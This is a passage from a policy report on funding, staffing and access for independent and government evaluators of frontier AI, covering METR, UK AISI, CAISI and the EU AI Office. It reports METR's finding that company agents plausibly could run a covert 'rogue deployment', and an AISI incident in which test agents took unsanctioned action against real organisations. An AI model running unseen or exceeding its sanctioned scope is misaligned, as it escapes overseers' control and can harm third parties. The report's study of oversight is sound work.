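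The price of a run varies just as much. Runs on the leaderboard cost an average of less than $2 each, so 30,000 would cost about $55,000. The test of reproducing papers costs about $475 per paper, so 30,000 attempts would cost more than $14 million. A non-profit could pay for the first but not the second, and the longest tasks often matter most for loss of control.

All of this supports a conclusion about only one behaviour of one version of a model. Strictly speaking, the result no longer applies once the developer retrains the model. Checking ten behaviours need not cost ten times as much as checking one, because an evaluator can search the same records for several kinds of misbehaviour. But a run is evidence about a behaviour only if the agent had a chance to show it. For example, an agent that spends an hour on a biology question may never come across a password it could steal.

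Researchers have found ways to make tests cheaper. For fixed lists of questions, an evaluator can cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reduction Hugging Face reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from using only tasks of medium difficulty. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting how an agent's run will end so that the evaluator can stop it early. These methods are useful for comparing two models. They are much less useful for finding rare failures, because a one-in-10,000 failure may be in a task the evaluator dropped or in a step after the run was stopped.

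Time can also be a tighter limit than money. To finish 30,000 runs in five days, an evaluator would have to complete 250 every hour, day and night. Axios reported that evaluators often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on how much they can use it. That cap could prevent an evaluator from finishing such a test on time, even with $300,000 to spend on it.

### Falling prices and rising bills

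The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for the most cost-effective models. An earlier estimate went as high as a factor of 1,000 a year, partly because it measured the price per word processed and didn't account for newer models using more words. On a test of graduate-level science, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

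Evaluators mostly need to test the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and did more reasoning before they answered. If that trend and the fall in the price of a given level of ability both continued, a test that costs $300,000 now would cost $30,000 to $60,000 next year on a model of the same ability, but $900,000 to $5.4 million on next year's best model. The trends come from three benchmarks and end in November 2025, so the exact figures are unreliable, but there is little reason to expect falling prices to make frontier testing cheap.

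The falling prices do help evaluators check for older abilities. Once a frontier model has crossed a dangerous threshold, smaller developers will eventually build cheaper models that cross it too, and evaluators can afford to check many more of these.

Evaluators have also raised much more money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant of about $17 million, part of a $38 million award for work with the research organisation RAND. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. The $300,000 test would use less than half a percent of that. The same test would use 4% of the $7.5 million that AVERI had raised by its launch, but AVERI planned to study auditing more than carry out audits, so it will rarely have to pay for one.

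These sums are small compared with what developers spend. To count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. METR's $71 million is 0.7% of that minimum. But an evaluator doesn't need to spend as much as a developer, because it isn't building the model.

### Computing, access and staff

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent rather than money. It had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's account of the interview. Barnes has also written that AI companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs people who could otherwise work at those companies, and has to compete with them on pay. Kahn notes that AI companies often hire away the few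 people with the skills to audit them.

An evaluator with more money could attract talent by offering higher salaries. But if every evaluator raised salaries, they would mostly hire staff from one another until more people had learned the work.

Other evaluators have trouble getting access at all. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that voluntary access also caused the problem of expensive benchmarks. He is partly right. A law that required developers to give evaluators access could also require them to supply the computing power, but it wouldn't lower the price of unpublished software flaws.

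METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives an example of what access can achieve. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. However much computing power METR had, it could not have studied those models without access to them.

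Hugging Face disagrees that computing is a secondary problem. It argues that academics, government institutes and journalists who want to evaluate agents now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is plausible for a university group, where running a test once can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. It is less plausible for METR, but only because developers give METR most of what it would otherwise have to buy.

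The main limit differs between evaluators. Universities lack computing power, new evaluators lack access, and METR lacks staff. For audits of frontier developers, access matters most today, since an evaluator without it can't use its staff or computing power. A legislature could require developers to grant access fairly quickly. Staff would then become the main limit, because a law can't produce people who know what to look for.

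Clark's fourth premise therefore looks weak, at least for non-profits. A better argument in his testimony for public computing power is that people would learn to assess AI systems by using it.

### Free credits and donations

The third premise is that only government can pay for verification without compromising outside evaluators' independence. The cheapest alternative is for the audited company to let evaluators use its models for free. METR accepts free access but takes no money from AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash or credits, though some decline, and promises that payment never depends on the result.

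Credits make economic sense because they probably cost the developer less than their list price, and an evaluator can't easily spend them on anything except testing. Their main weakness is that the developer can stop giving them. The EU's code of practice reduces this problem by requiring developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, although a company could still be slow to provide it or set a low cap.

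Another drawback of credits is that an evaluator using a company's ordinary connection sends its test questions to the company in readable form, and the company could train its next model on them. Secure enclaves like the one in the AVERI trial can prevent this.

Philanthropy pays for staff as well as computing, and it doesn't make verifiers depend on developers or governments. METR has many donors, including foundations and individuals, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But donors can change their priorities, and some have views about the outcome. AVERI's early funders included Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which writes standards that auditors could check. This isn't improper, and both presumably want the audits to be good. Still, a country that relied on donations to fund verification would let donors decide which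 risks get examined.

### Public money and public computers

Taxpayers already pay for some outside evaluation. METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Hatheway wants a network of independent institutes at universities and non-profits, with stable funding from government and philanthropy. The institutes would test models before and after release, and examine privacy and the reliability of information as well as national security. She suggests redirecting existing subsidies for technology companies to the institutes.

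Tax money is the best way to fund work that no company wants, such as tests of harms that no law covers yet. But legislatures can cut this funding every year, and the public would be paying to check products that earn private profits.

Clark wanted the money to go into computers, particularly the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared facility for American researchers. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private partners, and has given hundreds of projects computing time, data or models. The partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, so a programme meant to make researchers less dependent on industry relies partly on industry donations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported turning the pilot into a lasting operation. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to establish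 the resource permanently in law, but neither had passed into law by the end of 2025.

California has a similar plan called CalCompute. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. But that part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it, and the cluster would still have to be built after it was designed.

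Even a large public cluster would not let anyone examine a closed model unless the developer handed over the weights. Researchers could use it to study models with public weights, develop better tests and repeat one another's results. They could also run the worst-case retraining that OpenAI thought few outsiders could manage. These are good reasons to build one, but demand might be hard to satisfy. Clark mentioned that Canada had been increasing its academics' computing power since the mid-2010s, and that they still wanted more than it could supply.

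Governments could get more for their money by requiring evaluators to share their data. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same test on the same model, then publish only a score. If they published full records where it was safe, others could spend their budgets on new tests. An auditor would still have to repeat a sample of the tests to check that the records were genuine.

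### A levy on developers

A levy would make developers pay without letting them choose who examines them. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested funding auditing at scale through pooled industry money and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". If five developers each spent $10 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.2% would raise $100 million a year. That would be enough to employ more than 200 people at AVERI's budgeted cost, though finding 200 qualified people would be harder than collecting the money.

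The United States has long funded drug review in a similar way, by charging the companies whose drugs are reviewed. In the early 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few staff, and reviews of new drugs often took two years or more. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines, and reviews became much faster. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and fees cover most of the cost of the review programme.

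Several features of the law would suit AI. Companies must apply to the FDA and cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. A small business can get the fee for its first application waived, which partly addresses the worry that fees keep out new competitors. Congress must also keep providing a minimum amount of public funding, so that fees add to it instead of replacing it.

The law gives companies some influence over how the FDA works, a weakness that an AI levy should avoid. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, whose money it could not do without. A permanent levy at a rate fixed by law would give developers less to bargain over. Deadlines also pressure reviewers to finish, and this would be worse in AI, where nobody has agreed on what a complete review involves.

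A levy on a handful of companies would also be less stable than fees from a whole industry. If one of five developers merged with another or stopped training frontier models, income could fall suddenly. The body collecting the levy could protect the evaluators by keeping a year or two's spending in reserve.

#### Keeping industry money out of the standard

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, would let industry pay for some parts of the system but not others. They were responding to a proposal by Demis Hassabis for an industry-funded standards body. They would separate three functions:

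- **Writing specifications** that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for this.
- **Building shared testing tools**, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. Industry would pay through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which produced the test questions AVERI used on Gemini.
- **Evaluating models.** Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do this, for example RAND for national security together with a civil rights group.

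They would also put multi-year funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This is a good idea because an evaluator with three years of guaranteed funding can hire staff, and guaranteed access means those staff will have models to test.

Their rule that no dollar an AI company has earned should influence the specification process is right in spirit but too strict. Taken literally, it would exclude a levy and even some ordinary tax revenue, since both come from AI companies. The money is a problem only if the companies can withdraw it or attach conditions to it. If a legislature fixes the rate and a public body spends the proceeds, developers have no more control over a levy than over any other tax.

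Specifications are also hard to separate from tools. Writing a shared set of test questions means deciding which requests are harmful and what counts as a failure, so a company that pays for the tools could influence the standard without joining the committee that writes it. Independent specialists could approve the questions while industry pays for the computers and software that run them.

Nguyen and colleagues agree with Barnes that talent will be the scarcest resource. Developers would at first lend engineers to help build the shared tools, which is reasonable as long as those engineers don't grade their own employer's models. For the longer term, the paper suggests scholarships in exchange for service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluation from becoming a route to a job at a developer. A levy could pay for all of this, including salaries, while developers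 supplied the computing power directly.

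## The capacity a public verifier needs

A levy or a public budget can pay for a verifier's staff and computers. It can't give the verifier a right to see an unreleased model, or make a minister act on what it finds. A public verifier needs at least seven things:

- technical staff, and enough pay to keep them
- computing power to run models many times and examine the records
- secure facilities and staff with security clearances
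- a legal right to see models, documents and people
- power to act on findings, or a quick route to someone who has it
- a budget stable enough for work that takes years
- protection from political direction, so that officials can report bad news about a company the government likes

Like METR, a public verifier has to compete with industry on pay. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, according to Hatheway. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more elsewhere. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants skilled people to join the government for "tours of duty". Short tours would bring in people who know current models, though many would hope to work for a developer afterwards.

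A public verifier needs security against spies, because a body that sees every developer's models before release would be among the world's most valuable espionage targets, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. It also needs to contain the models it tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of finding this, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting harm and has since begun to add such monitoring.

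A surplus of one part rarely makes up for a lack of another, because several things must happen in sequence before a verifier prevents any harm. It must see the dangerous model, recognise the danger and get someone to act. If each step has a probability, given that the previous one succeeded, the chance that all three happen is

*P*(see) × *P*(recognise) × *P*(act)

If the chances are 90%, 90% and 10%, the verifier prevents the harm about 8% of the time. Hiring perfect testers would raise that figure only to 9%, while a law that increased the chance of action to 50% would raise it to about 40%. The formula slightly understates the value of a body that can only publish, since a public warning lets hospitals and banks protect themselves even if the developer does nothing.

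### Three public bodies

AISI, CAISI and the European Commission's AI Office have very different strengths. AISI's funding and staff figures come from its *About* page, and its count of models comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the British and American bodies.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy officers |
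| Budget | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Part of the Commission's budget; offered about €9 million in 2025 for outside technical help |
| Computing power | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion | Little money of its own; the Energy Department has supercomputers | The EU has shared supercomputers, built mainly for research and industry |
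| Secure work | Close ties to the intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber security centre | Can work with US security agencies, though the NSA leads classified cyber testing | Limited, since national security belongs to member states |
| Right of access | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements | Legal right, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Power to act | Advice and public warnings | Advice; other officials control exports | The Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the market |
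| Political protection | Weak; part of a government department | Weak; staff have begun reporting informally to the White House | Moderate; part of the Commission, but bound by the AI Act |
| Models tested | More than 30 systems by December 2025 | Several, including Kimi K3 jointly with AISI | Has had power to compel evaluations only since August 2026 |

AISI has the best technical resources of the three but no legal powers. The 2025 Spending Review, which set British departments' budgets for several years, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), increasing the total by half. Because its funding is promised years ahead, AISI can hire people for projects that last longer than a single model.

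AISI's position in government is less secure. In July 2026 the new British government decided to disband AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and fold its work into a department that also covers business and trade. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who expected such a merger to take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. A department responsible for business may also be more reluctant to upset developers it hopes will invest in Britain.

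AISI's lack of a legal right of access mattered within weeks. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI's staff and £66 million a year could not get it access to a model that a developer wouldn't share.

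The EU AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks, and the size of the European market gives developers a good reason to cooperate. But its staff also draft guidance and carry out the rest of the AI Act, so fewer of them can test models than the headcount suggests. The office can hire contractors, but it still needs staff who can tell a thorough evaluation from a poor one before the Commission orders a company to withdraw its main product.

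### What AISI found out about GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's work on cyberattacks shows what a funded public body can do without the power to block a release. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent tries to break into. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the range had no active defenders, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

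AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for corporate, management and research work and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to complete the range in 2026.

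AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Each agent had to gain administrative control of a research network without instructions on how to do it, and two of the three succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
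| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

At those median costs, the 23 successful runs would total less than $7,000 at OpenAI's public prices. The larger expense was building a test that could still reveal something new, which took specialists five months. A government that spent its whole budget on computing power could have repeated the runs thousands of times, but it would not have had a useful test to run.

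The results have important limits, most of which AISI described itself. Nobody was defending the network, so the test did not measure whether a security team would have caught the agents. Staff had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the agents reach internal machines from their starting point, though without any passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the simulated company had no cloud services, which is unusual today. The tests are strong evidence that these models can get through a small hardened network on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could break into a large company undetected.

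AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model, and published the results on 1 December. It could not have delayed the launch, and the results don't show that it should have, since the public version had safeguards that were switched off for AISI's tests. But AISI could tell the people who defend British networks what it had found. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours. He expected models with downloadable weights to reach the same level during 2027. That gives defenders some notice, which may help them more than a short delay to one release when the capability will soon be widely available.

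Advice is less useful when the people at risk can't protect themselves. A company can patch its servers after reading an NCSC warning, but there is no equivalent fix for a population exposed to a new pathogen. For biological risks, a verifier without power to act therefore depends much more on the developer's cooperation.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI started the year with a good technical reputation but a small budget and little legal authority over developers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Congress gave the whole centre $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, and no law required developers to show it anything.

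In April the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House had him removed four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Hiring a director straight from a company that CAISI tests raises a reasonable concern, but conflict-of-interest rules could have dealt with it before he started, for example by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since.

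Accounts differ on how much testing CAISI did during this period. In June, Hyperdimensional wrote that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the release of Mythos, and could not communicate with other agencies. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that testing and research had continued as before. The two accounts may describe different weeks or different kinds of work. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them off the market, but the result apparently had little influence. White House staff, the Treasury secretary and business leaders argued over the decision, and nobody was required to take CAISI's results into account.

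The centre also became less visible. In May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department then deleted the details from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The centre and UK AISI still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the centre reports on foreign models but not American ones, it gives Americans little help in judging the products they mostly use.

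Transformer also noted that developers credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the reports they released with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. That fits the difference in the two bodies' budgets, though CAISI may have found flaws that the developers didn't attribute to it or that the government kept secret.

Since the summer, the administration has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that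 the centre still had no permanent leader and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Being closer to the president could help CAISI. Its findings were easy to ignore in June, and direct access to decision-makers might bring it more attention and money. But that access also makes it easier for decision-makers to soften a finding before anyone else sees it. Congress could limit that risk without giving up the access by requiring CAISI to brief the White House immediately and to publish its unclassified conclusions by a fixed date, which would make later interference easier to spot.

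Congress has begun to address CAISI's funding and legal status. In June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's annual budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and would probably help it recruit, but developers' cooperation would remain voluntary.

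It would also commission a study of whether to take CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense department, because the Commerce Department exists largely to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Moving it would not be enough. Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote the aviation industry in 1996, and the agency still approved the Boeing 737 MAX two decades later.

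### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017, relying heavily on Boeing's own staff.

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check, on the agency's behalf, whether a design meets federal rules. The manufacturer pays these employees and, when the 737 MAX was certified, also chose them. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 staff. The FAA at first kept some decisions on the 737 MAX for itself, but as the project went on it handed most of the certification plans to Boeing, including much of the work on MCAS.

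During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but did not fully update the safety documents it gave the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. Separate groups of officials had each received only fragments of information about the software. The panel thought that FAA specialists who understood the whole system would probably have asked for a closer examination.

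The House transportation committee was harsher in September 2020. It found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about problems and not passed them on, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. But an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and the FAA should keep it. American aviation had become extremely safe under the same system. Congress kept delegation, but gave the FAA a say in which employees could act for it and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them.

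The case also shows why legal power is not enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the planes were not fixed. It had the authority to ground them but left them in service while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second plane crashed within five months of the first.

In several ways the comparison with AI fails:

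- Boeing's own employees made the findings. An outside verifier such as METR has much less to lose by criticising a developer, although it may still depend on the developer for access.
- The FAA had detailed rules and decades of accident data to judge MCAS against. An AI verifier has neither, so it would be even easier for a developer's staff to persuade officials that a weak test was good enough.
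- Everyone could see that the planes had crashed, and investigators could recover the flight recorders. A model's part in a cyberattack or an outbreak might never come to light.
- A developer can correct a flaw in a model much faster than Boeing can correct one in an aircraft, but an approval also goes out of date faster.

Only the first of these makes AI look safer than aviation. The FAA's problem was that the people who understood the system best worked for the company that wanted it approved, and the same is already true of frontier AI.

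### Testing models and overseeing testers

Like the FAA, which never planned to test everything itself, governments considering licensed private verifiers for AI hope to leave most of the testing to others and employ a smaller staff to supervise them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that it was unclear what role government testing would have if the largest companies also hired outside evaluators.

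Overseeing testers takes less work than testing. Suppose that five developers each release four models a year and that a thorough examination of each model takes 60 person-weeks. A government that tested all 20 models would need about 26 specialists. If it repeated only a fifth of the work to check private verifiers, it would need about five. But five people can't cover biology, cyberattacks and loss of control properly. If each field needed a team of at least four, the government would have to employ 12. Oversight still needs fewer people than testing, but staffing doesn't fall in proportion to the work, because even an occasional check needs the right specialist.

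#### The case that a government can oversee what it can't test

Officials can check many things about a verifier without being able to draw out a model's hidden abilities themselves. They can confirm that the verifier had 20 working days and access to the model without safeguards, that it owns no shares in the developer, and that its report gives the number of attempts. They can also have two verifiers test the same model and ask why their results differ. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board that inspects a sample of company audits without preparing the companies' accounts or repeating every audit.

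Governments can also use outside technical judgement. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres assess frontier models, with cleared federal agencies keeping the final decision. The idea comes from FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors do the testing. The centres already work under contract to the Defense Department, so the government could start using them sooner than it could build a new agency. If skilled testers are as scarce as METR finds, moving a hundred of them into government might also leave private verifiers with too few.

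#### The case that it can't

A report can satisfy every procedural check and still be wrong. An official who has never brought out a model's hidden abilities has little basis for judging whether the verifier missed one that a better tester would have found. Comparing two verifiers doesn't help if both use the same published methods and miss the same ability.

Zero Energy is good evidence for this view. Skilled people at AISI and the NCSC reviewed the network's design before any model attacked it. They found no complete way in and overlooked the router mistake. Nobody knew how weak the network was until the attacks. Officials who only read a verifier's plans and reports would be even less likely to notice what the verifier had missed.

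National security strengthens the case for expertise inside government. A private firm can't test whether a model reveals a classified weapon design if its staff aren't allowed to know the design, and it can't compare a model's attacks with methods that only intelligence agencies have seen. Outsiders can run these tests only if the government first clears them and gives them the secrets. The research centres show that this is possible, but someone inside government must still understand the results well enough to act on them.

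Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way to keep such secrets from making the whole system secret. A small cleared group in the intelligence agencies would use its knowledge of threats to improve the tests, but would not write them. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only the details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. They want these levels settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more without defined limits. The administration's secret testing framework suggests their concern is justified.

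On balance, a government that can't test models can oversee how private testers work but can't check their technical conclusions. That is enough for audits of whether a developer followed its own framework, but not for the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, whose plans an official would have to approve on their merits. A government that relies on these verifiers needs its own testing team in each major area of risk, large enough to repeat a sample of their work and to run the classified tests. CAISI could probably do this with about the $100 million a year that Obernolte has in mind, if developers had to give it access. With $10 million and voluntary agreements, it would mostly have to accept the verifiers' conclusions without checking them.

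Smaller countries may never be able to afford a team in every area, but they can share teams with other countries. AISI agreed to exchange research findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and announced a collaboration with Germany in June. Sharing would save each country from building the same tests, as long as the partner doing the testing can get access to the models. A government that relied on AISI in September would have had no pre-release findings on Mythos 5.1 unless the US government shared its own.
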